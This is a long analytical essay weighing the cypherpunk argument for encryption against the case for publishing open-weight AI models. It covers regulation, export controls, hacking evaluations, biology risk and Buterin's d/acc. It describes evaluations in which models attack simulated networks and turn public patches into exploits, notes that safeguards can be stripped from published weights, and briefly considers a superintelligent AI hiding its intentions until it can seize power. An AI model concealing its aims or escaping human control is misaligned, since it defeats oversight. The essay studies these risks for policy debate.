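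The plan works on a company's reputation and does not touch the copies, and there are some signs that this might be effective. Before any rule existed, Airbnb responded to the report by saying that its AI "runs overwhelmingly on U.S.-origin models" and that it used a few Chinese ones only through approved American providers. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya predicted the opposite on the All-In podcast, Freedom Bunker reports, saying that a company would rather publish a notice nobody reads than go out of business. The government might also have had to make a disclosure, since Reuters had found that a government website used an Alibaba model to search proposed regulations.

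Officials would have trouble checking what companies disclosed. A congressional report published that month gives figures from OpenRouter, where 60 percent of American requests in August went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The report warns that these figures could "drastically understate" the total, because they leave out companies that run the models on their own machines. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, takes this as a sign of how far the models have spread. The missing data also confirms the third step of the cypherpunk argument, since Congress does not know how many copies are in use. But a government can still question any large company. The investigators wrote to and met with Airbnb, DoorDash and the coding company Anysphere, and learned how they used Chinese models.

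A ban on Chinese models would be hard to define. Anysphere built its coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, so lawmakers would have to decide whether a ban covers American models derived from Chinese ones. Investigators can sometimes identify the original model by comparing the two sets of weights, but only if they have both. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank that opposes a ban, recommends that the government "Regulate conduct, not code", and Friedberg said much the same on All-In when he proposed punishing what people do with software. That approach avoids the question of a model's origin, but it doesn't try to prevent harm that later punishment can't repair.

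### Chips and future releases

Cypherpunks could write the next encryption program on computers they already owned, but the next large model needs chips, which governments can control because they are physical goods. An American rule of November 2026 requires licences for chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and caps the computing power that Chinese firms can rent. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that rented machines supply two-fifths of China's computing power for AI. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says there that the rule closes real loopholes but will make others more important. Members of both parties are pushing for stricter controls in the annual defence bill (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

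The rule doesn't affect the Chinese models that Americans have already downloaded, but it may delay their successors. China's draft export controls and DeepSeek's release policy both apply before publication, when one organisation still has the only copy and the cypherpunk steps haven't begun.

American law on weights has hardly begun to adapt. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration imposed export controls on the weights of the most powerful closed models and exempted published ones. The Trump administration began to rescind the rule in May, according to *The Open Weight Paradox*. The reversal came from a change of government and policy, so it is poor evidence that the spread of copies weakens laws. American courts haven't settled whether the Constitution protects weights as speech. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends that any licensing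 scheme include the protections speech would receive, whether or not weights count as speech.

Supporters of open weights have meanwhile had success with lobbying, which May distrusted. MacCarthy believes that the administration's voluntary safety reviews exclude open-weight models partly because Nvidia and the Little Tech Association, a new lobby group, campaigned for open models. If he is right, the freedom of open models in 2026 depended partly on requests from powerful companies, and a later administration could decide differently.

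### Mistakes that nobody can recall

The five steps work just as well for a tool that should never have been released. A developer can delay publishing a model but can't undo its publication. Waiting is therefore useful whenever the danger is uncertain and further tests might reduce the uncertainty.

OpenAI delayed its open-weight model gpt-oss for this reason in July 2025. It fine-tuned a version to perform malicious tasks, concluded that the model was not substantially more dangerous than others already available, and released it. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without its safeguards have appeared since. DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks, without presenting comparable tests. If any of the three companies had misjudged the risk, it could have warned people but could not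 have withdrawn the files.

May had conceded much of this objection in 1988. He wrote that the state would try to halt the spread of cryptography, citing drug dealers, tax evaders and national security, and that "many of these concerns will be valid". He expected criminals to use the technology and foresaw markets for assassination and extortion, which he called abhorrent. But he argued that none of this would stop the technology from spreading.

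That reply is a forecast, and May did not treat it as certain. In a later message to the mailing list, he put his side's chance of winning at about 80 percent and the chance that it had already won at perhaps 30 percent. He expected opponents to use some heinous crime to argue for restrictions, so he urged members to "deploy as much crypto stuff as possible" beforehand. If deploying faster improved the odds, the outcome depended partly on what the cypherpunks did, and they could not disclaim responsibility for it by calling it inevitable.

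*The Cyphernomicon* gives a better reply, presenting a choice between privacy, even if some criminals escape, and the invasive methods that would catch them. Someone who defends publication on this ground accepts the harm and argues that the freedom is worth it. The argument can succeed for encryption, because the mathematics makes a message far easier to protect than to break into. Whether it succeeds for models depends on what people can do with them.

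Mistakes in encryption software were also easier to correct after release than mistakes in open-weight models. The cipher in Zimmermann's first version of PGP turned out to be weak, and he replaced it in the next. Old copies remained, but they mainly endangered the people still using them, who had good reason to upgrade. A fraudster with a dangerous model has no such reason and will keep using it even if its maker publishes safer versions.

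Supporters of open weights can answer that restrictions are also hard to undo, and that a worse government may inherit them, as Jeffries warned about institutions in general. Published weights protect people against that government because nobody can recall them. This argument is a good reason to worry about licensing, but it applies equally to a harmless model and to one that helps somebody make a weapon.

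The blogger Scott Alexander takes a position between the two in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*. He doubts that open weights can last in the long run, but he would rather wait for this to become clear than put political effort into a ban now. The best closed models have been about six months ahead of open ones for several years, and he expects that lead to give people time to see a danger and prepare for it. Uren cites measurements by Britain's AI Security Institute that put the gap at four to seven months. Six months is enough to repair some software or persuade a company not to publish a model, but legislatures usually need much longer. The lead also does not help if the danger comes from a model that is already public.

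The cypherpunk premise that published work outlasts a ban applies fully to small models, which their owners can copy and run without anyone's help, but poorly to the largest ones. Even if a government can't erase the files of a large model, it can close the few facilities that can run it.

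## Why encryption favours the defender and whether models do

The cypherpunks believed that a private person with one home computer could keep a secret from a government that owned thousands. They were right about encryption, because encrypting a message takes almost no work and breaking it can take more than any government could do.

A cipher scrambles a message with a key, a string of bits that are each either 0 or 1. Anyone who has the key can unscramble the message at once. An eavesdropper who doesn't have it, and who knows of no flaw in the cipher, has to try one key after another. A key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so every added bit doubles the search. For 128 bits, the number of keys is

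2¹²⁸ ≈ 3.4 × 10³⁸

An eavesdropper who could try 10¹⁸ keys a second, more than the fastest known supercomputer could manage, would need 3.4 × 10²⁰ seconds to try every 128-bit key. That is about 10¹³ years, or nearly 800 times the age of the universe. On average the right key would turn up halfway through, which would still take nearly 400 times the age of the universe.

| Key length | Number of keys | Time to try them all at 10¹⁸ a second |
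|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10¹² | About a millionth of a second |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | Less than a tenth of a second |
| 80 bits | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | Two weeks |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | About 10¹³ years |

The US government understood this, and for much of the 1990s it let companies freely export most encryption software only if its keys were 40 bits or shorter. The government's own standard cipher, DES, used 56-bit keys. In 1998 John Gilmore led an Electronic Frontier Foundation project that built a DES-cracking machine for less than $250,000. It found a key in 56 hours.

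The user hardly notices a longer key. AES, the cipher that replaced DES, does 10 rounds of scrambling with a 128-bit key and 14 with a 256-bit key, so squaring the number of possible keys adds about 40 percent to the work of encrypting. A citizen whose opponent becomes a thousand times richer can cancel the advantage by adding ten bits to the key, which multiplies the number of possible keys by 1,024.

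Nobody has proved that these ciphers have no shortcut, and a large quantum computer would break some of the older methods of agreeing on a key. Governments more often get round encryption than break it, by infecting a phone, seizing a laptop or threatening its owner. But they have to do this to one person at a time, so encryption protects a population from bulk searches even when it doesn't protect a particular suspect.

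Encryption favours whoever holds the key, honest or not. Ransomware gangs encrypt a hospital's files with their own key and offer to sell it to the hospital, which has no better chance of guessing it than the police have of guessing a dissident's.

### Richer opponents stay ahead

A language model doesn't give its user the advantage that encryption gives a defender. Both sides in a contest get better results by spending more on computing, whether they use a larger model, let it work for longer or run it more times. If a ministry doubles its spending, a citizen can't offset the increase with a step as small as adding ten bits to an encryption key.

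Extra money does buy less and less. Vals, a company that evaluates AI models, tested how well several of them could break into simulated company networks, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian report on a late-2026 WIRED story. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, which only approved customers can use, met about 81 percent of the objectives, and a downloadable DeepSeek model met 73 percent. In the harder scenario, which required getting from one company's network into another's, OpenAI's model scored 27 out of 31 and DeepSeek's scored 21. An attempt cost $17 to $46 with OpenAI's model and $2 to $3 with DeepSeek's.

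The poorer side therefore came close for about a tenth of the price. That could help a small charity test its own website, but it could help a thief just as much, because a model that can find weak points in its owner's network can also find them in a stranger's. Zimmermann's PGP was different because it made its users better at keeping secrets without making them better at reading other people's.

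### What a local model hides

Open weights do resemble encryption in one way, which is that they can keep a person's questions private. When somebody sends a question to a hosted model, encryption hides it from eavesdroppers in transit, but the company has to decrypt it to work out an answer. Mathematicians have found ways to compute on encrypted data, but these methods are still far too slow for a large language model. A person who runs the weights at home doesn't need them, because the question never leaves their computer. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which spends much of its time on the dangers of open weights, counts this privacy among their benefits.

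Like a cipher, a local model can protect its user's privacy against a government with far more computing power. Even a weak model on an old laptop keeps its owner's questions as private as the strongest model would. An investigator who wants those questions has to get to that laptop, which makes bulk collection harder. However, an encrypted message stays secret even after an enemy copies it, while the questions on the laptop stay secret only until someone reaches them. They also lose this protection if the model looks something up on the web.

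A local model also doesn't hide its owner from anyone who watches her in other ways. Her phone company knows where she has been, her bank knows what she has bought, and a friend may have told a hosted chatbot about her. Models make such records much cheaper to search. Suppose a security service collects 1,500 words a day from each of a million people. At 250 words a minute, reading one day's collection would take 100,000 hours, or 12,500 people working eight-hour shifts. The same text is about two billion tokens, which a language model could process for $200 at 10 cents per million tokens, a plausible price for a small model.

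The small model would misunderstand a lot, and innocent people would suffer for its mistakes, but the service could still afford to watch everyone. If it used an open-weight model, no supplier could stop it. An encrypted messaging app protects Gladstein's dissident from this better than a model on her laptop does, because the service can't read her messages, though she could use both.

### How far open-weight models trail

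Epoch AI estimates that a person who has to rely on downloadable models is a few months behind the best closed ones. It measures the gap with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. In October 2025 it estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by three months on average. In May 2026 it put the average gap since January at four months, or 8 points on the index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

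Epoch's scores are rough. It gave 151.6 to Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, and 158.2 to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released three days later. Its range of uncertainty for Kimi's score runs up to 159.3, above its central estimate for GPT-5.5. Developers can also train their models with well-known tests in mind, which would make a weaker model look closer to a stronger one than it is.

The most careful comparison of hacking ability is AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. AISI first gave two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. The tasks ranged from problems that a data analyst might solve to ones that usually take ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models of February at all four levels of difficulty.

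AISI then had the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was released seven months before it and wasn't at the frontier even then.

| Test | Open-weight model | Months behind |
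|---|---|---|
| General index, October 2025 | Average of the leaders | 3 |
| General index, May 2026 | Average of the leaders | 4 |
| 70 short hacking tasks, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| 70 short hacking tasks, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 |
| Attack on a simulated network, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 |
| Index of hacking ability, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |

AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025, so its figures suggest that the gap narrowed. AISI notes that the simulated networks had no defenders or alarms, and that it probably underrated the open-weight models slightly because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. It trusts the network results less than the short-task results because it has fewer networks, and it can't tell whether a model that stalled lacked hacking skill or lost track of a long job. It also warns that the results don't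 measure abilities outside hacking.

A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. In April 2026, two months before GLM-5.2 came out, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the biggest jumps that AISI has recorded. So although the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking at its release, it still called the model significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. AISI and CAISI later tested Kimi K3 together. The Decoder reports that it beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin at turning known flaws in Chrome into working attacks.

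The most recent estimate is from Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch AI on 16 October. They found that GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Their test differs from AISI's, so the larger figure doesn't show that the gap has widened again.

These comparisons are between models that mostly run in data centres. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a finding from August 2025 that models small enough to run on a single graphics card match the frontier within a year or less. If that still holds, the model on the dissident's laptop is up to a year behind those her government could rent.

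### Whether defenders need the same models

Supporters of open weights often say that criminals will get powerful models anyway, so honest people need them too. Alexander gives their slogan as "when AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI". Zimmermann wrote in 1991 that if privacy is outlawed, only outlaws will have privacy. Both lines copy an older slogan about guns, so the similarity doesn't prove that supporters of open weights got theirs from the cypherpunks.

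The slogan had some support in July 2026, when Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 after closed models' safeguards had hindered its investigation of the break-in. Clem Delangue, the company's head, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a French AI-risk non-profit, calls this overstated. He says in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* that a ransomware crew can change tactics in a week but a hospital can't.

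Defenders have gained a great deal from strong models, but the biggest measured gains came from closed ones. Early in 2026 the Firefox team searched the browser's code with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which led to fixes for 22 security flaws. The team then tried an early version of Mythos Preview, and a single release fixed 271, according to the announcement quoted in Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026). A zero-day is a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about.

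Anthropic had given Mythos Preview to selected companies in April through the Project Glasswing programme. A later study, summarised in a social media post shown by Mediafax, compared 13 of those companies with 267 Chinese technology firms that could not get the model. The 13 disclosed about 36 more flaws a month each, on a base of 29. Compared with 26 large companies outside China, the gain was only about 40 percent. Anthropic chose the 13, so they may have been better prepared than most, and a count of flaws doesn't measure how many break-ins the fixes prevented.

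A program can still be unsafe after its maker finds and fixes most of its flaws, because an attacker needs only one. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and its maker fixes 90. If a criminal has a one in ten chance of finding each of the other ten, he will find at least one about 65 percent of the time. If the maker had fixed 99, the criminal's chance would be 10 percent.

It also matters who searches for flaws first. If a software maker has already searched with a model, a criminal who runs the same model will mostly find flaws the maker has fixed. AISI values the gap between closed and open models because it gives defenders with the best closed models time to prepare. A head start on criminals therefore helps companies like Mozilla more than equal access would. It helps defenders whom the AI companies haven't approved very little, unless somebody else repairs the software they use.

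Mozilla develops Firefox in public, so anyone can see a fix in the code before users receive it. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, gave GLM-5.3 fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks for six releases of Firefox at about $1,000 each. The attacks needed one click from the victim. Z.ai had held back the model's weights for two weeks in August to strengthen its safety and security controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

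Closed source code gives little protection against the same method. Anthropic tried Mythos Preview on 21 security updates for the core of Windows, whose source code Microsoft doesn't publish, and the model produced eight complete attacks. It also produced eight from 18 Firefox updates. Anthropic can refuse such requests from its customers, but Z.ai can't refuse anyone who has downloaded GLM-5.3. Once a model's weights are public, people can remove its safeguards, and its maker can't restore them.

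Having an equal model doesn't solve this problem for a defender, because she still lacks the update. Software makers have to ship fixes faster, and hospitals and offices have to install them. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) predicts that organisations will eventually use AI to find and repair flaws in the software they run, without waiting for its maker. Open weights would suit this well, since repairing its own software would give a small organisation a reason to own a capable model. In late 2026 this was still mostly a forecast.

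Some defences do share the strength of a long key. Researchers had repeatedly escaped from the sealed-off process in which Firefox runs a web page's code by tampering with objects that more trusted code relied on. Mozilla changed the browser's design so that nobody could alter those objects, rather than fixing each escape separately. In *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, Mozilla's engineers say they found what the model failed to do as interesting as what it did, because it tried to get past these layered defences and couldn't. A good design can hold against a more capable attacker without the defender having to buy a more capable model. But such design is hard work, and most software has no security team comparable to Mozilla's.

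In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) looks back on what people had begun to call "Black October", when researchers disclosed a series of critical flaws, including one in GitLab, which many companies use to store their code. Lambert had argued against banning open models, and he now writes that the risks have started to materialise. He also sees reports of overworked security responders as a sign that the system is working. The disclosures alone can't show whether he was wrong, since researchers publish flaws so that people can repair them, and closed models may have found many of these flaws.

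The companies with the best closed models offer defenders a compromise. On 5 November, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* announced a model that finds flaws, develops fixes and is trained to stay within limits that the researcher sets. Only selected customers can use it. Restricting access answers the worry about thieves, but it makes OpenAI the judge of who counts as a defender, and OpenAI may not select an activist group whose opponent is a government. Open weights give such a group a tool that it doesn't have to apply for, but they also give the tool to its opponent, which probably has a better one already.

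### Biology

Defenders gain less from having equal models in biology than in software, because a population can't be protected with an update. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that models now do better than people with doctorates at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and working out why an experiment has failed. On some of these tests they beat the experts by as much as 60 percent. Even with good advice, an attacker still needs materials, equipment and manual skill for an experiment to succeed.

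Defenders also face bottlenecks, and more advice wouldn't remove most of them. Moderna settled the design of its coronavirus vaccine in January 2020, within days of scientists publishing the virus's genetic sequence. American regulators authorised it that December, after human trials and while factories were still starting up. A model that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved a few days out of eleven months. One that shortened trials or manufacturing would help more, but a citizen with a copy on her laptop couldn't use it to shorten either.

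Stockpiles, cleaner indoor air and early detection of outbreaks protect people whatever model an attacker has, and whether or not the public can download the weights of a capable one. Buterin's answer is to speed up protections of this kind. If a downloadable model did make an attack easier, the public would face the danger without gaining an equivalent defence.

### Yeomen and serfs

Alexander's August 2026 essay in Astral Codex Ten accepts most of this but still opposes a ban for now. He thinks an AI can truly belong to its user only if its weights are open, and that if AI becomes as important as many people expect, open weights could be "the difference between being free yeomen vs. corporate serfs". Yeomen farmed their own land, while serfs worked a lord's land on his terms. Alexander says there are other ways to keep that independence, but they are fewer and harder.

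He would nonetheless let the government ban open weights after the first serious harm, and expects that it will. He argues that the public's response to 9/11 and COVID showed that people hate preparing for a disaster and overreact once one has happened. Campaigners who demand precautions early use up all their goodwill and lose, so he thinks they should demand them early only when waiting for the first small disaster would be too late.

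He applies this test to three dangers. A superintelligent AI that meant to seize power would hide its intentions until it was sure of winning, so there would be no small disaster first, and people have to prepare in advance. With hacking, criminals would do billions of dollars of damage, there would be a panic, and the government would act long before the internet collapsed.

Biological attack is the hardest of the three cases for him. He notes that the median death toll among the non-state bioterrorist attacks listed on Wikipedia is zero, and that agents such as anthrax and ricin don't spread from person to person on a large scale. He argues that AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, and that the government will ban everything once somebody kills two people instead of one.

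The median is a poor guide to this danger, because the worst attack matters far more than the typical one. Alexander's argument about gradual change is stronger, but it depends on how fast effectiveness grows. Going from twice as effective to a thousand times is about nine doublings. If effectiveness doubled every four months, that would take three years, and somebody would probably try an attack in the meantime. If it doubled every month, it would take nine months, and there might be no warning. Alexander raises this objection and calls it the strongest one. He replies that AI would probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking alone would get the government's attention first.

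Alexander's plan also conflicts with the premise that publication outlasts prohibition, because a ban after the first harm couldn't recall the model that caused it. De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, avoids some of this problem by proposing that governments test models before release and restrict only particular dangerous abilities. He admits that separating one ability from a model is technically hard. Alexander would presumably reply that nobody will pass such a rule until something has gone wrong.

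Events in the autumn of 2026 partly tested his forecast. A major break-in at Hugging Face, though carried out by closed models, was followed by a month of alarming disclosures. By late November American officials were discussing whether to make companies disclose their use of Chinese models, which is far short of banning everything. Either the harm wasn't yet serious enough to cause the panic he expects, or governments panic less readily than he thinks. The second possibility would weaken a plan that relies on governments reacting.

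Supporters of the liberty argument have their own reason to dislike the plan. It would let people own their models only until a stranger misused one, which is a weak form of ownership. Yoav Artzi, a computer scientist at Cornell, complains in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026), a post from the month before Alexander's, that self-interest on all sides has taken over the debate. If he is right, these supporters also have unreliable allies, because companies that back open weights for business reasons could drop them quickly after a disaster.

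Open weights might also disappear without a disaster or a ban. *Open Weight Durability* (2026) argues that nobody releasing large models is earning back what they cost, and that releases continue because of overinvestment, prestige, lax regulation and the lead that OpenAI and Anthropic have over everyone else. It calls it doubtful that a Chinese laboratory that overtook Claude or GPT would publish the weights. Citizens would then be permanently behind whoever was in front, by a gap that could grow, which is a problem that people encrypting messages don't have.

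The premise that wide possession protects more than it endangers was close to true of encryption, but it applies poorly to open-weight models. Only the privacy of a person's own questions carries over mostly intact, and a model doesn't have to be close to the most capable to provide it.

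## Defensive accelerationism and the decentralization movements

Vitalik Buterin accepts that some technologies favour attackers, and he doesn't expect wide possession of AI to fix that. He also distrusts any government or company that would take charge of the danger. With defensive accelerationism, or d/acc, he hopes to avoid relying on either wide possession or central control by building protective technology first. He came to the idea from cryptocurrency, whose designers had spent decades trying to do without a trusted intermediary. They called their systems "decentralized", but used the word in several different senses.

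### From electronic cash to decentralized AI

Eric Hughes's manifesto listed electronic money among the tools of privacy, and the cryptographer David Chaum had already designed a form of it. In Chaum's system, a bank signs a digital coin without seeing its serial number, much as someone can sign a sheet of paper through an envelope lined with carbon paper. When a shop deposits the coin, the bank can recognise its own signature but can't tell which customer spent the coin. Chaum's company, DigiCash, sold the system in the 1990s, but the coins worked only while DigiCash and its partner banks ran the servers, and the company went bankrupt in 1998.

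That year Wei Dai, a computer engineer, proposed b-money, a scheme that did without the bank. Every participant keeps a copy of everyone's accounts and updates it when somebody announces a payment. Dai began the proposal by saying that Timothy May's crypto-anarchy fascinated him. Nakamoto's Bitcoin paper cites b-money, and Buterin's white paper for Ethereum discusses both b-money and Bitcoin. Each step from the cypherpunks to Buterin is therefore documented, which is unusual in the history of the liberty argument.

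Dai hadn't found a practical way to make all the copies of the ledger agree when somebody tried to spend the same coin twice. Nakamoto solved this with a race between computers called miners. Each miner gathers recent payments into a block and looks for a number that, combined with the block, gives a result below a set target. Miners can find the number only by guessing, but anyone can check it at once. The winner adds the block to the chain and earns new bitcoins, and everyone else builds on the chain that took the most work. Reliably reversing a payment takes more than half of the network's computing power.

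A bitcoin belongs to whoever holds its key, and no bank can freeze it. Running the network has become less open. A home computer could mine in 2009, but specialised machines soon outperformed it, and the economists Igor Makarov and Antoinette Schoar estimated in 2021 that about 50 miners controlled close to half of the mining capacity. It is less clear who controls the rules. In 2017 most of the large miners and many companies agreed to double the size of blocks, then gave up because too many users running their own copies of the software wouldn't adopt the change.

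Buterin was nineteen when he proposed Ethereum. According to the blurb of his essay collection *Proof of Stake*, he wanted to extend "power shared among users" from currency to apps, organizations and society. An early test came in 2016 with The DAO, an investment fund that a program on Ethereum ran without managers. Some 11,000 people had put about $150 million into it, and an attacker used a flaw in the program to drain about a third of the money. Ethereum's developers then published new software that moved the money back, and most users adopted it. Those who objected kept the old ledger going as Ethereum Classic. Although thousands of computers ran Ethereum, a small group whom users trusted had written the change.

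Decentralized AI applies the same methods to models. Its networks issue tokens to people who supply chips, run AI agents or train models, as Bittensor did for the Covenant-72B run. *Crypto Bubble Check* (Frances, 2026) reports that the sector's tokens were worth $18.9 billion in early November 2026, and that seven of the largest had fallen by an average of 29.7 percent in 30 days. Contributors paid in these tokens lost almost a third of their income in a month, while their electricity costs stayed the same.

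| Step | Who owns it | Who runs it | Who sets the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| DigiCash | The customer holds the coins | One company and its partner banks | The company |
| Bitcoin | Whoever holds the key | Miners, mostly specialised firms | Developers propose, and people who run the software accept or refuse |
| Ethereum | Whoever holds the key | Since 2022, people who deposit ether | Much the same, with a stronger lead from its founders |
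| Decentralized AI networks | Usually whoever holds the token | Contributors with suitable chips | Token holders, a company or both |
| A published model | Everyone with a copy | The user if it is small, a host if it is large | The maker, for the next version |

Published weights are more decentralized than Bitcoin in one respect. Zhao's test, in *The value of decentralization is in empowering people to act decisively*, is whether both halves of a system keep working after it is cut in two. Two halves of Bitcoin would soon have conflicting ledgers. Copies of a model don't need to stay consistent with each other, so a country that cut itself off from the internet could keep using every copy inside its borders.

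### Why defence comes first

In a manifesto published in October 2023, the investor Marc Andreessen urged society to embrace technology and markets and rejected calls for caution. Buterin (2023) replied the next month in *My techno-optimism*. He agreed that technology has made life far better, but argued that the direction of its development matters as well as the speed, and that the pursuit of profit won't automatically lead in the right direction.

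Buterin argues that a free society can last where people can protect themselves easily, because they don't need a strong ruler to do it for them. Where attack is easy, he says, people fight until somebody wins or submit to whoever can protect them. His favourite example is Switzerland, whose mountains made invasion difficult while its neighbours went on trading with it. In his follow-up essay, *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) adds Zomia, the highlands of Southeast Asia where people long lived beyond the reach of the surrounding states.

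Buterin says that free societies do best when defence is easy, and his examples support that modest claim. Easy defence doesn't by itself make a society free, since Afghanistan is mountainous and hard to conquer but isn't liberal. Encryption is a good modern example of easy defence because it lets people keep secrets without asking anyone for protection.

Vitalik Buterin sorts defensive technology into four areas. Physical defence includes solar panels and batteries, which keep a town running when an enemy hits the power grid. Biological defence includes clean indoor air and early detection of outbreaks. Cyber defence covers attacks where people can readily agree afterwards who the attacker was. Its tools include mathematical proofs that a program does what it should. Information defence covers cases where people can't agree, such as disputes over propaganda. One tool for this is Community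 Notes, which attaches a correction to a post on X when raters who usually disagree find it helpful.

In his 2025 essay, Buterin imagines how these would work together in 2042. A new virus appears in a city. Makers of pocket air testers update them to detect it, and most people rely on air filters already in place. A man with an immune condition asks the AI assistant on his own device to recommend only the safest restaurants. About 60 percent of people wear a mask when the tester beeps and stay home if they are infected, and the outbreak dies out. If filtering had already cut the number of people each patient infects to two, and these precautions stopped 60 percent of the remaining infections, each patient would infect 0.8 others and the outbreak would shrink.

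An open model running locally plays a small part in that story. It protects its owner's medical details and helps him avoid crowded rooms. The filters and testers stop the virus, and they would work as well for someone with no AI.

### What fails without each part

Buterin explains d/acc by removing one part at a time. Without the preference for defence, he says, it becomes a decentralized form of effective accelerationism, or e/acc. He places some of the enthusiasm for "decentralized AI" in this category, including that of people who call themselves d/acc but openly say that their interest is offence. He argues that spreading AI widely might stop the particular tyrant they fear, but that in a world where attack is easy, either somebody eventually causes a catastrophe or somebody offers protection from one and stays in power. Having many AIs also would not keep humans as a whole from losing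 control to them.

This criticism also applies to the liberty argument when its supporters treat publishing a model as enough. Buterin wants tools that help builders and defenders more than attackers. A capable general model doesn't meet that standard on its own, because it finds flaws both for people who want to fix them and for people who want to exploit them. His circle hasn't always kept this distinction clear. *The d/acc Vision* (Buterin, 2024), his notes to a short talk at Ethereum's d/acc day in November 2024, lists decentralized AI among the day's themes.

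Without decentralization, a central authority controls defence. Buterin cites a scenario in which everybody wears a "freedom tag" that streams video to a computer watching for dangerous behaviour. He objects that central authorities are often the source of the danger. During Covid, he argues, governments funded risky virus research that may have started the pandemic, though scientists still dispute this, and the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the disease was airborne. He also counts secrecy about how companies make vaccines and food as a mild form of central control.

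Without acceleration, society would try to stay safe by standing still. Buterin thinks this sacrifices too much, since growth has done people so much good, and doesn't last, because whoever breaks the rules most cleverly gets ahead. He concedes that restraint sometimes works, as with nuclear non-proliferation, but says it can't work forever.

### A balance among many AIs

Many supporters of open weights hope that if thousands of people and companies have strong AI, none of them will be able to dominate. Buterin calls this "polytheistic AI" and finds it appealing, but he doubts it would be stable. He explained why in a 2024 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast.

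His point concerns the shape of growth. Suppose one AI starts 10 percent ahead of another. If each improves at a rate proportional to its ability, both grow exponentially and the leader is still 10 percent ahead a century later. But an AI that helps to improve itself might grow faster than that. If the rate were proportional to the square of its ability, the lead would widen:

| Growth of the AI that started behind | Growth-adjusted lead of the AI that started ahead |
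|---|---|
| None yet | 1.1 times |
| 2 times | 1.2 times |
| 5 times | 1.8 times |
| 10 times | 11 times |

Nobody knows which curve AI will follow, and the square is only an illustration. It shows that open models that stay half a year behind could still fall further behind in ability every year, so a steady delay of months may not be reassuring.

In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, Nielsen (2023), a scientist who writes about the risks of technology, agrees with Buterin that many rival AIs are unlikely to stay balanced, since information industries so often end up with one dominant firm. Nielsen finds Buterin's evidence that people reject the alternative, a single body developing advanced AI, less convincing. Buterin had asked his Twitter followers whether they would prefer that one body develop advanced AI with a ten-year head start or that everyone wait ten years, and most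 chose to wait in all nine versions of the question. Nielsen points out that people who follow the founder of Ethereum are likely to dislike central control.

In the long term, Buterin proposes building AI as a tool that works closely with a person, and eventually connecting the two through devices that read brain signals. He wants a security-minded open source movement to lead that work, because he wouldn't trust a company's closed-source software with people's thoughts.

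### Liability and the pause

The objection Buterin found most compelling came from people who work on AI safety. They argued that if human-level AI was three years away and superintelligence three years after that, there was no time to clean the air and secure the world's software, so somebody also had to slow down the dangerous work. Buterin admitted that he had proposed no specific way to do that in 2023, and in 2025 he proposed two.

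Buterin began by warning against rules fitted too closely to present conditions. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required safety tests for models that cost more than $100 million to train. Buterin disagreed with critics who called the bill a threat to open source, because the threshold spared almost every open model of the time. He objected that cost had stopped being a good sign of danger, since DeepSeek later trained a model near the frontier for about $6 million. He also thought that a military was the most likely source of an AI disaster and that any government would exempt its own military.

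Buterin's preferred measure is liability, which makes people pay for damage they cause. He would start with users, because they decide what a model does. Users who might have to pay will want an AI that follows instructions closely, which he thinks is also the safer kind to build. Making users liable also gives companies less reason to close their models, check customers' identities or refuse to serve whole countries.

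One objection to holding users liable is that they may be anonymous or poor. Buterin replies that most of an AI company's customers are neither, and that they will demand products that don't expose them to lawsuits. He concedes that this isn't enough, so he would also hold AI developers and the companies that run models for others liable. He thinks the law could put a kind of tax on control, under which people may build things they don't control, but owe the public some of the control if they keep it.

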